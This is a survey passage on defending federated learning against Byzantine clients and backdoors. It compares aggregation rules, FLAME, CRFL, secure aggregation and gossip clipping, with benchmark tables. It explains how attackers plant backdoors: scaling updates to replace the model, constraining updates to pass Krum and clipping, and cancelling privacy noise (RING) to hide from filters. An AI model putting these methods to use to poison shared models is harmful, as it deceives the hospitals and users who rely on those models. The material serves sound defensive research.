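With 60% Byzantine clients on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, LiD-FL reached 71% to 73% accuracy with a neural network under all six attacks tested. These figures are for the best model on its final list. Averaging, the median, the geometric median and norm bounding each fell to about 1% or lower under at least one attack, though norm bounding beat LiD-FL against random noise, with 78%. The data were IID, and the convergence proof assumes both IID data and a strongly convex loss. On heterogeneous data, honest clients might well prefer different models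 and split their vote. Liu and colleagues leave that case to future work.

A server can also use trusted data to choose from a list of candidates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that this can take far fewer trusted points than the data have dimensions, whereas FLTrust's bound needs the root dataset to grow with the number of parameters. Earlier list algorithms produced only rough candidates, so the final choice was rough too. The 2025 paper studies how to make the lists more accurate.

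### Computing every gradient several times

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) needs neither clean data nor a list, but the server must decide which gradients each client computes. It divides the clients into groups of 2s + 1, where s is the number of attackers to tolerate. All members of a group compute the same sum of gradients from the same data, and the server uses the majority answer. Even if all s attackers are in one group, the other s + 1 members outvote them, so the final model is identical to one trained without attackers.

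A second version uses an error-correcting code. It arranges the gradients in a circle and gives each client 2s + 1 consecutive ones to combine into a single vector. The server can then use the mismatches to identify which clients sent false vectors. Chen and colleagues prove that any scheme with exact recovery must compute each gradient at least 2s + 1 times on average. A client computes each gradient at most once, so there must be at least 2s + 1 clients, and attackers must still be a minority.

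DRACO was tested on 45 rented machines, 5 of them attackers, with the large image network ResNet-152. Under one attack, a round took about 68 seconds with DRACO's group version, compared with 30 for plain averaging and 254 for the geometric median. The geometric median's time was mostly server computation, which the three-step approximation in RFA would probably shorten. DRACO's extra time came mainly from the clients, whose computing time rose from under 2 seconds to 21.

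To tolerate 5 attackers, a federation would need 11 clients to hold copies of the same records. Hospitals that federated to keep their records private could not provide those copies.

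## Do these rules stop backdoors?

Most of the guarantees above limit the distance between the aggregate and the honest average, but a very small change to the parameters may be enough to create a backdoor that makes the model err on a few chosen inputs.

An aggregate can satisfy the definition of robustness and still contain a backdoor. For example, suppose a linear model has a million weights and outputs the weighted sum of an input pattern of +1s and −1s. The attackers pick one pattern as the trigger and shift every weight by 0.001, up where the trigger has a +1 and down where it has a −1. On the trigger, the shifts add up and move the output by 1,000. On an unrelated pattern, they mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 1. The whole shift has length 1, which is less than the error of 2.7 that the median's guarantee allowed in the earlier example with a million parameters.

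The convergence theorems don't rule out backdoors either. They concern only the honest clients' data, which normally contain no triggered inputs, so a backdoored model can fit those data as well as a clean one.

### Replacing the whole model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that one client in one round can plant a backdoor in a model trained by averaging. The attacker starts from the shared model G and trains a copy X on a mixture of normal and backdoored examples. In their version of FedAvg, the server computes

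G_new = G + (η/N) · Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G)

where Lᵢ is the model that selected client i returns, N the total number of clients and η the server's step size. The attacker sends the update

(N/η) · (X − G)

and the new model is then approximately X. This is the same trick as in the proof that averaging fails, except that the attacker doesn't need to know the other updates. Near the end of training they almost cancel one another.

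In the image test, N was 100 and η was 1, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100. Without this scaling, the shared model would have moved only 1% of the way to X. The word prediction test had about 80,000 clients and an η of 800, so the factor was also 100.

The attack success rate rose to nearly 100% in one round, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. One backdoor made an image classifier label cars in front of striped walls as birds. Another made a keyboard model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Large honest updates soon erased backdoors planted early in training, but those planted near convergence lasted much longer.

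Krum made the backdoor attack easier. It returns one client's update without averaging it with the others, so the attacker doesn't have to scale up the malicious update. The update only needs to be close to the current model, because Krum tends to select such updates late in training. In a round with 1,000 clients, attackers had a high chance of being selected even when they were a tiny fraction of the clients. To get past other filters, Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a term to the attacker's training loss that penalizes unusual-looking updates, a method they call constrain-and-scale.

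*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than slow poisoning over many rounds.

### Clipping, and inputs that no honest client has

In 2019, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* reported that norm bounding with a little added noise largely stopped model replacement. The test used digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, and the attackers tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. One attacker took part in every round, which corresponds to attackers making up 3.3% of all clients.

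About 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. With a threshold of 3, the attacker had to keep its change to a length of at most 0.1 before multiplying it by 30. That threshold stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. A threshold of 5 didn't stop it, but adding noise helped. Even without a defence, the attack was weaker when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

Honest clients in this test could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s, so their training kept counteracting the backdoor. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) avoided this by choosing inputs that hardly anyone has. They trained an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a digit classifier to read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. During training, their attacker repeatedly pulled its model back to within a fixed distance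 of the shared one, so that the update would stay within the clipping threshold.

With one attacker in every tenth round, such backdoors got past norm bounding, Krum, Multi-Krum, RFA and weak noise. An attacker who could only poison data also got past norm bounding and RFA. Krum rejected this attacker's updates because their norms were too large, and so did Multi-Krum on the image task.

Both results can be right, because the honest clients held different data in each experiment. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half of the rare examples, correctly labelled, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong. The filters also harmed honest clients with unusual data. In another test, ten honest clients held correctly labelled photos of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of their updates.

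Wang and colleagues also proved a link to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Suppose changes of size ε fool a network on m chosen inputs. Then a change to one layer's weights, of length at most

ε · √m / ρ

produces the same errors on the unaltered inputs and leaves the other outputs as they were. Here ρ is the smallest singular value of the layer's activation matrix, which is small when the layer responds similarly to different inputs. The proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are inputs to control or preserve, so it doesn't cover most networks trained on large datasets.

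Later tests confirmed that clipping works unevenly. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro found that three Reddit backdoors still succeeded 60 to 70% of the time under clipping. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) used rare words as triggers, so the attack had to change only those words' parameters, and clipping barely weakened the backdoors. The attack in *FTA* (2023) adapts its trigger, and its malicious updates were small enough that clipping changed them little.

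### FLAME

These results led to defences designed specifically for backdoors. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combined three partial remedies. In each round the server works in five steps:

1. Measure the angle between every pair of clients' models.
2. Find a cluster containing more than half of the clients and discard every model outside it.
3. Take the median distance S between the clients' models and the current shared model, and shorten any longer update to S.
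4. Average the remaining models.
5. Add random noise with standard deviation λS to every parameter.

Clustering removes models that point in an unusual direction, clipping limits models scaled up to dominate the average, and noise is supposed to erase backdoors in updates that resemble honest ones. An attacker who controls fewer than half the clients can't push the median distance outside the range of honest clients' distances.

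Nguyen and colleagues derive the noise from differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one training record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If poisoned examples hardly affect what the model learns, they can't plant a backdoor. The formula is

λ = (1/ε) · √(2 · ln(1.25/δ))

With the strict values ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, λ is about 4.8. In a model with a million parameters, the noise would be about 4,800 times as long as the longest permitted update, and the model would be useless. Reducing the noise to the length of one such update would require an ε of about 4,800, which would make the guarantee meaningless. The formal proof covers only linear models, and the evidence for neural networks is experimental. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) studies how privacy noise can even help attackers hide.

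### A certificate for each prediction

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies individual predictions. After each round, the server clips the whole shared model to a maximum length and, except after the last round, adds noise to it. To classify an input, the server makes M noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote of their predictions.

The certificate depends on the margin of that vote. For an error tolerance α, the server lowers the winner's share and raises the runner-up's by √(ln(1/α)/(2M)). With M = 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, this correction is about 6 percentage points. A vote of 600 to 350 becomes 54% to 41%, so the server can issue a certificate. A vote of 540 to 440 becomes 48% to 50%, so the server abstains.

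If the attackers changed their training examples by less than the certificate's radius, the certificate guarantees that the prediction would have been the same without the attack, though the prediction may still be wrong. The theorem also assumes that each malicious client attacks only once and that they all attack in the same round.

The radius varies from input to input and covers only backdoors of limited magnitude. An attacker who adds photographs of a different aircraft, rather than altering a few pixels, can easily exceed that limit. More noise enlarges the radius, but *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) notes that it also noticeably reduces accuracy.

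### Ordinary rules against recent backdoors

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen et al., 2025) compared robust rules under the same conditions. Attackers controlled 10% of clients and didn't know which rule the server used. After the model had converged, they attacked whenever the server selected them during the next 300 rounds. They then left, and the honest clients trained for another 300 rounds.

The table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack and how many rounds the rate stayed above 50% after the attackers left. The last column is for model replacement in a single round.

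| Rule | Fixed patch, CIFAR-10 | Rounds it lasted | Rare inputs, FEMNIST | Rounds it lasted | Model replacement, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58% | 263 | 92% | 198 | 99% |
| Median | 60% | 6 | 89% | 50 | 50% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 20 | 93% | 36 | 1% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 81% | 70 | 97% | 139 | 23% |
| Krum | 5% | 0 | 97% | 132 | 76% |
| Norm bounding | 49% | 127 | 94% | 184 | 0% |

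Norm bounding stopped model replacement, as the 2019 experiments had suggested, but it did little against patient attackers. No rule in the table stopped the backdoor on rare inputs. The fixed-patch backdoor was more successful under the trimmed mean and the geometric median than under plain averaging. Dao and colleagues call Krum reliable against repeated attacks, but the rare-input backdoor's 97% success rate under Krum contradicts this.

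Backdoors faded faster under the median and the trimmed mean than under averaging. The server's step size may explain part of this difference, because Dao and colleagues found that backdoors take longer to plant and to disappear when the steps are smaller.

An attack called IBA, which trains a generator to produce its triggers, reached a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 under all six rules. Before any poisoning began, its triggers fooled the model on up to 60% of test images. To that extent they are adversarial examples, which no aggregation rule can filter out because they work without poisoned updates.

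FLAME did badly, and the fixed-patch backdoor succeeded 84% of the time. Only 4% of the updates FLAME rejected in rounds with attackers were malicious. Rejecting clients at random would have done better, since at least 10% of clients were malicious in each of those rounds.

### An attack designed for Krum

Krum's 5% result against the fixed patch came from attackers who didn't know they were facing Krum. *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) tested attackers who did know. Three of the ten clients in each round were malicious, the most that Krum's original proof allows.

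The attackers can't see honest updates, so they train six clean models on their own data as substitutes. They first train the backdoor alone, then continue at half the learning rate while reducing their update's distance to the nearest substitutes. Finally, they move the update towards the substitute with the best Krum score and rescale it to a typical length.

| Attack | Success under Krum | Success under Multi-Krum |
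|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up backdoor | 8% | 5% |
| Constrain-and-scale (2018) | 76% | 99.5% |
| Krum-Proxy (2026) | 100% | 99.7% |

The new attack made a difference against Krum but was hardly needed against Multi-Krum, which had already failed against the 2018 method. Although the attack was designed to imitate Krum's score, removing that part of the training loss lowered average success under Krum only from 88% to 86%. It also made the model's accuracy less stable.

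### Splitting the trigger or adding attackers

A distributed backdoor splits a trigger among several clients. For example, four attackers might each train on one of the four small bars that make up the trigger. Earlier studies reported that this made backdoors stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect. *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and found that none had compared attackers using a split trigger with the same number of attackers using the complete one.

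The comparison used 875 training runs. Going from one attacker to several with the same complete trigger raised the attack's success rate in every setting, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among a fixed number of attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the split and complete versions had the same tuning. In a replication of the original attack, a single client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four clients that attacked once each.

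Splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were far apart. With one piece in each corner of the image, the split trigger beat the complete one on several datasets, and its advantage grew after the attackers left. But the models also responded to single pieces. The best one typically worked 86% as well as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. A test that uses only the full trigger can therefore miss pieces that work on their own.

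Lian and colleagues also tested defences with 4 malicious clients out of 100, selected at random in the same way as the honest clients. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust kept the attack success rate below 3%. On CIFAR-10 with a complete trigger, the rate was 9% under Multi-Krum, 21% under FLTrust, 28% under FLAME and 71% under clipping with noise.

FLAME's 28% is far better than its 84% in BackFed. BackFed's attackers controlled a larger share of clients and put more poisoned examples in each batch. Implementation may matter too. Lian and colleagues had to repeat all their CIFAR-10 defence runs because their code had mishandled the statistics that some network layers store.

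### How many attackers, and for how long

Three studies measured how well Multi-Krum, a rule designed to resist untargeted attacks, stops backdoors on CIFAR-10. All three used rounds of ten clients, but their models and triggers differed.

| Study and attack | Malicious clients per round, on average | Success under Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues, fixed patch | 0.4 | 9% |
| Dao and colleagues, fixed patch | 1 | 12% |
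| Subramanian and colleagues, scaled-up backdoor | 3 | 5% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, constrain-and-scale | 3 | 99.5% |

Multi-Krum stopped backdoors triggered by an ordinary patch when up to 10% of clients were attackers, and even at 30% if their updates were conspicuously large. It failed when 30% of clients were attackers who disguised their updates. These tests don't show how successful disguised attackers would be with an ordinary patch if they made up only 4% or 10% of clients. For backdoors triggered by rare inputs, a 2020 test found that one disguised attacker in every tenth round was enough to defeat Multi-Krum.

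Dao and colleagues also gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious clients in each round. A real server would have to guess this number, and if it guessed too high, Multi-Krum could discard some of the unusual examples that would correct a backdoor.

How long a backdoor lasts depends on whether the attacker keeps taking part in training. An attacker whose phone takes part only once has to plant the backdoor in a single update, and norm bounding is effective against that. A malicious hospital can renew its backdoor every round, so it hardly matters how quickly the backdoor would otherwise fade. If the hospital leaves, the median or the trimmed mean may reduce the time the backdoor lasts from hundreds of rounds to a few dozen, but this helps only if honest clients keep training the model before anyone relies on it.

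## What if the server may not see the updates, or there is no trusted server?

Clients in a federation keep their data local, but their updates can reveal it. *Giskard* (2026) describes attacks that reconstruct training records from the gradients a client shares. Many federations therefore use secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In its simplest form, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, or mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel in the sum.

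This removes the information that most robust rules need. In the earlier seven-client example, where two attackers send −10, the server learns only that the total is −14.9. Seven honest clients that each sent about −2.13 would produce the same total. The server cannot sort the values or measure the distances between them. The geometric median is a partial exception, because RFA needs only weighted averages to approximate it.

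### Proving that an update is short

Norm bounding doesn't compare clients, so a client can show that it obeys the bound without revealing its update. The usual tool is a commitment, a number that hides a value but prevents its sender from changing it later. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, use commitments of the form

c = v · G + o · H

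where v is one coordinate of the update, o is a random number, and G and H are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. A norm check can then work in three steps:

1. Each client publishes a commitment to every coordinate of its update.
2. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the committed vector is no longer than M and reveals nothing else.
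3. The server rejects clients without a valid proof and opens only the sum of the remaining commitments.

With M = 1.5, the two clients that sent −10 can't produce a proof. If they send −1.5 instead, they pass, and the average is 0.30, the same as under ordinary clipping. The server also has to fix M in advance or find a private way to compute it, because it can't see the updates to measure their usual length.

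A commitment on the 224-bit curve that Lesaignoux and colleagues use takes about 29 bytes, so committing to each of a million parameters takes about 29 megabytes, compared with 4 megabytes for the plain update. They list RiseFL as a system that checks constraints on individual updates in this way. Their own protocol has an optional length proof, but they warn that checking it could take a lot of computation with many clients.

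### Comparing updates that nobody can read

Rules such as Multi-Krum need more than a separate proof about each client. One solution is to split every update between two servers. A client that wants to send 0.7 might give 5.2 to one server and −4.5 to the other. Neither share alone reveals the value, but the servers can add updates by each adding the shares it holds. They have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden values.

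Squared distances require one multiplication per coordinate for every pair of clients, or about 5.5 billion multiplications per round with 32 clients and 11 million parameters. The median and the trimmed mean need comparisons instead, which require even more resources, so most of these systems support rules that filter whole vectors.

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured this overhead and proposed a method called ABBR to reduce it. The two servers multiply their shares by the same public matrix of random +1s and −1s, which requires only additions and subtractions. With 32 clients, this shrinks each update from 11 million numbers to 2,332. With high probability, the squared distances between updates stay within 10% of their true values, apart from a common scale factor. The servers use the short vectors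 to filter out clients, then average the full updates of those that remain.

The table gives the total cost of one round, including preparation.

| Rule, parameters, clients | Time, full vectors | Time, ABBR | Traffic, full vectors | Traffic, ABBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum, 266,000, 4 | 5 s | 0.5 s | 4.6 GB | 0.01 GB |
| Multi-Krum, 266,000, 128 | 7,889 s | 321 s | 6,259 GB | 86 GB |
| Multi-Krum, 11 million, 32 | 14,845 s | 132 s | 16,141 GB | 3.7 GB |
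| FLAME, 11 million, 32 | 14,840 s | 133 s | 17,217 GB | 3.7 GB |

Without the compression, a single round of training a modest image model takes four hours and 17 terabytes of traffic between the servers. ABBR cuts the time to about two minutes. It also supports FoolsGold, which penalises clients whose updates are suspiciously alike, and FABA, which repeatedly drops the update furthest from the average.

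An error of 10% can make a malicious update look more central than an honest one. ABBR therefore takes any accepted update that is longer than the median and shortens it to the length of the shortest update in the round. In the experiments, ABBR was almost as robust as the same rules without compression. It can't be expected to stop attacks that already fool Multi-Krum when the server can see the updates. The privacy guarantee requires two servers that follow the protocol and don't collude, so clients still have to find two organisations they trust to run them.

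Lesaignoux and colleagues list several other designs. BREA and ByzSecAgg run Multi-Krum-style rules on secret shares, ShieldFL compares the directions of encrypted updates, and SEAR relies on protected hardware.

### How privacy noise gives attackers room

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the sum and the finished model can still reveal something about the data. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. A client can add the noise itself so that it doesn't have to trust the server. The client shortens each training example's gradient to length at most C, sums the gradients of b examples, adds noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the sum, and divides by b.

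The noise makes honest updates differ more, and the error a robust rule is permitted grows with that difference. For example, suppose C = 1, σ = 1, b = 100 and the model has a million parameters. The noise in each coordinate is 0.01, so its length is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10, while the gradient can't be longer than 1. With 4 Byzantine clients out of 20, no rule can have a robustness coefficient below one third, so even the best possible guarantee allows an error of about √(100/3), or 5.8, which is nearly six times the length of the longest possible gradient.

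Every way of reducing this figure has a drawback. Less noise weakens privacy, and larger batches require more data from each client. Assuming fewer attackers lowers the coefficient but weakens the guarantee. Client momentum with β = 0.99 would reduce the error to about 0.4, but only if the same clients keep returning. According to *Giskard*, impossibility results limit how much privacy, robustness and accuracy a system can guarantee at once when it combines robust rules with noise added by the clients.

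Noise also weakens backdoors, which is why FLAME adds some to the shared model. Malicious clients that add the prescribed noise make their backdoor harder to detect but weaker, while skipping the noise leaves it stronger but easier to detect. *Your Privacy My Cloak* presents an attack, RING, that keeps the backdoor strong while still using the noise to hide it.

Each of the m attackers in a round draws a random vector zⱼ of the prescribed size, and they all subtract the average of their m vectors:

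ζⱼ = zⱼ − (z₁ + … + zₘ)/m

Suppose four attackers draw 3, −1, 2 and 0 for some coordinate. They subtract the average, 1, and add the resulting 2, −2, 1 and −1 to their updates. Each attacker's noise looks roughly like everybody else's, but the four values sum to zero, so they cancel when the server averages the updates, leaving the backdoor at full strength.

The table gives the attack success rate on MNIST when two of the 30 clients in a round were malicious, under a moderate privacy setting (ε = 5). The defences include FreqFed, which compares updates after a frequency transform, and FLShield, in which clients vote on one another's models.

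| Defence | Attackers add the required noise | Attackers add none | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 89% | 87% |
| Multi-Krum | 20% | 95% | 94% |
| FLAME | 14% | 11% | 83% |
| DeepSight | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| FLShield | 19% | 23% | 91% |
| FreqFed | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| MESAS | 13% | 15% | 4% |

FLAME and FLShield caught attackers that skipped the noise but missed RING. Multi-Krum and FreqFed failed against both. MESAS, which clusters updates by six statistics, stopped RING in this test, but the model's ordinary accuracy fell to 53%. RING's success rate averaged 90% across four datasets and all six defences.

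RING needs at least two attackers in the same round. With exactly two, their noise vectors are opposites, and a server could find them by looking for such pairs, so larger groups are safer for the attackers. If a defence removes some members of a group, the noise no longer cancels completely, but less remains than if each attacker had added independent noise. The paper also tested several countermeasures, and all of them reduced accuracy or privacy.

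### Auditing a server that sees everything

Clients may be willing to show the server their updates but not trust it to combine them honestly. In the method Lesaignoux and colleagues propose for this case, clients send their updates to the server and publish commitments to them. The server scales the updates to the same length, adds them up, and uses the sum as a reference direction. It then averages the updates whose cosine with this reference is large enough.

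The server then proves in zero knowledge that it computed the cosines correctly, applied the threshold and averaged exactly the updates that passed. Auditors can check that it considered every properly submitted update, but they don't learn which clients it rejected. The proof replaces the cosine test with a comparison of squares because square roots and division are awkward to prove. The design doesn't use the median or Krum, because proving that the server sorted the values or compared all the distances correctly would take much longer.

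In tests on three datasets with 20 or 30 clients, attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points under this rule, compared with 2.8 under the median and 4.1 under Krum. The proofs took minutes to produce and check and filled hundreds of megabytes, which may be acceptable for a few hospitals that train for weeks. However, the basic filter checks only an update's direction, so a very long update in an acceptable direction would pass, and the server would restore its original length before averaging. None of the six attacks tested exploited this.

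### Averaging with neighbours

Peers can also train with no server at all. In gossip learning, each peer has its own copy of the model, trains it locally, and then moves it towards its neighbours' copies. If xᵢ is peer i's model and wᵢⱼ the weight of its link to peer j, the step is

xᵢ ← xᵢ − η · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

where η sets how far each peer moves. Without attackers, repeated steps bring all the copies to their common average.

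A Byzantine peer can now send a different model to each neighbour. This is the part of the generals' problem that a single server made trivial. One remedy is an agreement protocol, in which peers forward what they received to one another and accept a vector only when enough of them report the same one. All honest peers then have the same list of updates and can apply the same robust rule to it. With unsigned messages, more than two-thirds of the peers must be honest, as in the generals' problem, and the peers have to forward entire models many times.

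Classical approximate agreement doesn't require identical outputs, but every honest peer must end up inside the region spanned by the honest starting points. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) notes that iterative methods need at least (d + 2)f + 1 peers to achieve this with f Byzantine peers and d parameters. A model with a million parameters would need 1,000,003 peers to tolerate one attacker. The paper therefore requires only that communication bring the honest peers closer, on average, to the honest mean.

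Clipped gossip meets this weaker requirement by limiting how far any neighbour can pull. In the version that Gaucher and colleagues propose, a peer with links of equal weight works in four steps:

1. Compute the difference between its own model and each neighbour's.
2. Sort the differences by length, and take the length of the 2b-th longest as the threshold, where b is the assumed number of Byzantine neighbours.
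3. Shorten every longer difference to the threshold.
4. Take the gossip step with the shortened differences.

Suppose six peers are all connected to one another. Five are honest and hold 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. The sixth reports its value as −10 to the peer at 1.0 and as +10 to the peer at 1.4. One step with η = 1/5 gives the following.

| Peer | Without the attacker | Plain gossip | Clipped gossip |
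|---|---|---|---|
| At 1.0 | 1.02 | −1.18 | 0.94 |
| At 1.4 | 1.02 | 2.74 | 1.16 |

Plain gossip drives the two peers far apart. With clipping they end up closer together than they started, although they still disagree.

### How well connected the peers must be

The number of attackers a network can tolerate depends on how its honest peers are linked. Gaucher and colleagues measure this by the algebraic connectivity μ₂ of the honest part of the network, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records its links. It is small when a few links hold two halves of the network together. If all links have weight 1 and each honest peer has at most b Byzantine neighbours, no algorithm can have a guarantee based on these two numbers unless

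2b < μ₂

For a fully connected network, μ₂ equals the number of honest peers, so the condition says that fewer than a third of all peers may be Byzantine. Twenty honest peers in a ring have a μ₂ of about 0.1, which is too low for the condition to allow even one Byzantine neighbour. Giving each peer more honest neighbours doesn't necessarily help. If two groups of ten honest peers are each fully connected but only a single link joins them, μ₂ is at most 0.2, although every peer has at least nine honest neighbours.

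To illustrate the limit, suppose the peers form three groups, every peer has k links into each of the other two groups, and one whole group is Byzantine. An honest peer can receive conflicting information from the other two groups over equally many links, so it can't tell which group is Byzantine. Here b is k and μ₂ is at most 2k, so the condition fails. A specific network beyond the limit may still be safe, but proving it would require some other measure of its structure.

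The guarantee for the version of clipping described above holds when 4b < μ₂, which allows just under one fifth of the peers in a fully connected network to be Byzantine. Dropping the b longest differences instead of shortening them would lower the proven limit to one ninth. The limit for IOS, an earlier method, shrinks as the network grows and is about 1% with 100 honest peers. The original ClippedGossip algorithm is proven to work only with a clipping threshold that depends on knowing which peers are honest.

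Repeated exchanges bring the honest peers into agreement, but the attackers' influence builds up. With 20 honest peers and one attacker, all connected, the theorem for a single exchange limits the squared error to 20% of its original value. After many exchanges, the bound rises to 125%, so the peers may end up further from the honest average than they started, even though they agree with one another.

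Gaucher and colleagues also designed an attack that pushes apart the two most weakly connected halves of a network. On MNIST, this attack damaged ClippedGossip, IOS and the rule that drops differences more than A Little Is Enough did, but the new clipping rule withstood it well.

### Which peers an attacker would choose

In a peer network, an attack's success can depend on which peers the attacker controls, whereas with a central server the choice of clients doesn't matter if their data are alike. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) scores a set of Byzantine peers by how much of their influence reaches honest peers during training. If W is the matrix of averaging weights, the entries of Wᵗ give the weight that travels from one peer to another in t rounds. The score adds the weights from Byzantine to honest peers over all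 rounds and averages them over the honest peers. An attacker who knows the network can search for the set with the highest score without training any models.

With 50 peers, 5 of them Byzantine, and plain averaging, the best placement for the Byzantine peers depended on the shape of the network. When a few hubs had most of the links, the backdoor success rate was 20% with random placement and 60% with optimised placement. In a ring of ten small, fully connected groups, it was 39% with random placement and 44% with optimised placement, because no position there is much better than another.

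Robust rules don't remove this advantage. Gabrielli and Tolomei reran published tests of BALANCE, a rule in which a peer accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to its own. They kept 4 of the 20 peers Byzantine and changed only which 4. The backdoor success rate rose from 39.2% to 99.8% in a random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% in a ring.

BALANCE was also very permissive in these tests. Its threshold started at 1.5 times the length of the peer's own model and shrank gradually, so an all-zero model would have passed for the first 81% of training. The placement result also assumes that the attacker can choose any peers, whereas a real attacker may be limited to the machines it can break into.

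### Is a peer network more robust than a server?

Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, argue that decentralised learning is always less robust than federated learning, although its supporters often claim the opposite because it has no single point of failure. When a server limits each contribution, each of n clients has an influence of 1/n on the shared model. In decentralised learning, a peer has an influence of about 1/k on a neighbour that averages k models, and k is usually much smaller than n. A peer can also see its neighbours' individual models, send each neighbour something different, and attack one victim without disturbing the others.

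Their main attack uses the same algebra as the attack on plain averaging, but repeats the calculation for each neighbour. They tested it against self-centred clipping, in which each peer clips its neighbours' models around its own. One Byzantine peer among nine reduced every honest peer's accuracy on MNIST to 9.8%, compared with 63% to 87% without an attack. A second attack isolated a single victim, whose accuracy fell to between 9% and 24%.

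These results are weaker evidence against clipping than they seem. One of the two networks was a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around. If it was the usual three-by-three grid, the honest peers have a μ₂ of exactly 2 and some have one Byzantine neighbour. Then 2b equals μ₂, and the later theorem by Gaucher and colleagues rules out a general guarantee. The attacker also knew every message in the network.

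Connecting every peer to every other reduces an attacker's influence to 1/n, but the number of messages per round grows with n² instead of n. Raynal and colleagues found that even in such a network, a simple attack did more harm than with a server, because the attacker could send each peer a different model. Their argument is convincing as long as the server is honest, but a compromised server can replace the whole model, which no single peer in a well-connected network can do. The choice therefore depends on whether participants have more reason to distrust the server or one another.

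Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* that the training protocol matters more than the shape of the network. Some decentralised methods solve one joint optimisation problem instead of averaging separately trained models, so results about gossip averaging may not apply to them.

A peer's own model is also only limited help in telling which neighbours are honest. *On the Conflict of Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) argues that users who know enough to accurately reject malicious updates have little to gain from collaborating, while those with the most to learn can't judge the updates they receive.

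### Training with strangers

When anyone can join over the internet, one person can register many machines, so nobody can assume that attackers control less than a third or half of the total. Robust aggregation then needs a way to limit membership or make cheating expensive.

*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) describes one such system, designed for hospitals without a central server. Small committees of peers judge each update by its direction and the length of each of its layers. They publish their votes and the numbers behind them, so any peer can repeat the calculation and expose a false vote. The system permanently removes peers only for provable misconduct, such as casting a false vote or submitting an exact copy of another peer's update. It suspends peers for unusual updates, because an honest hospital with unusual patients can produce them. Validation took 92% less time than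 in a system that retrains each model to check it.

Some large language model projects have used similar checks. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on answers to practice problems that outside contributors' machines generated. Other machines computed the model updates from those answers. Validators partly recomputed the answers to confirm that the contributors had run the right model. The contributors never sent gradients, so their work didn't need robust aggregation.

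Gauntlet, a 2025 system, trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters using updates from paid strangers. Much like Zeno, it scores each update by how much it lowers the loss on sample data. This test can catch useless or openly harmful updates, but not a backdoor that leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged.

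## Which defences hold up in comparative tests?

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the datasets, attacks and number of attackers for their own tests, so results from different papers are hard to compare. In FLPoison, a benchmark released in February 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks under common conditions. They used two datasets, two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. They note that an earlier experimental comparison, by Li, Ngai and Voigt in 2023, covered model poisoning but not data poisoning.

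Eight of FLPoison's 15 attacks are model poisoning attacks designed to lower accuracy: Gaussian noise, sign flipping, A Little Is Enough, inner product manipulation, the attack by Fang and colleagues, Min-Max, Min-Sum and the mimic attack. The other seven start from poisoned data and are designed to cause particular errors. The models were a small network for MNIST and the larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Every client took part in every round, as in a cross-silo federation. The data were either IID or moderately heterogeneous (a Dirichlet α of 0.5). The training algorithms were FedSGD and what the benchmark calls FedOpt, which amounts to FedAvg with equal weights at the server step size of 1 used here.

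### Accuracy under model poisoning

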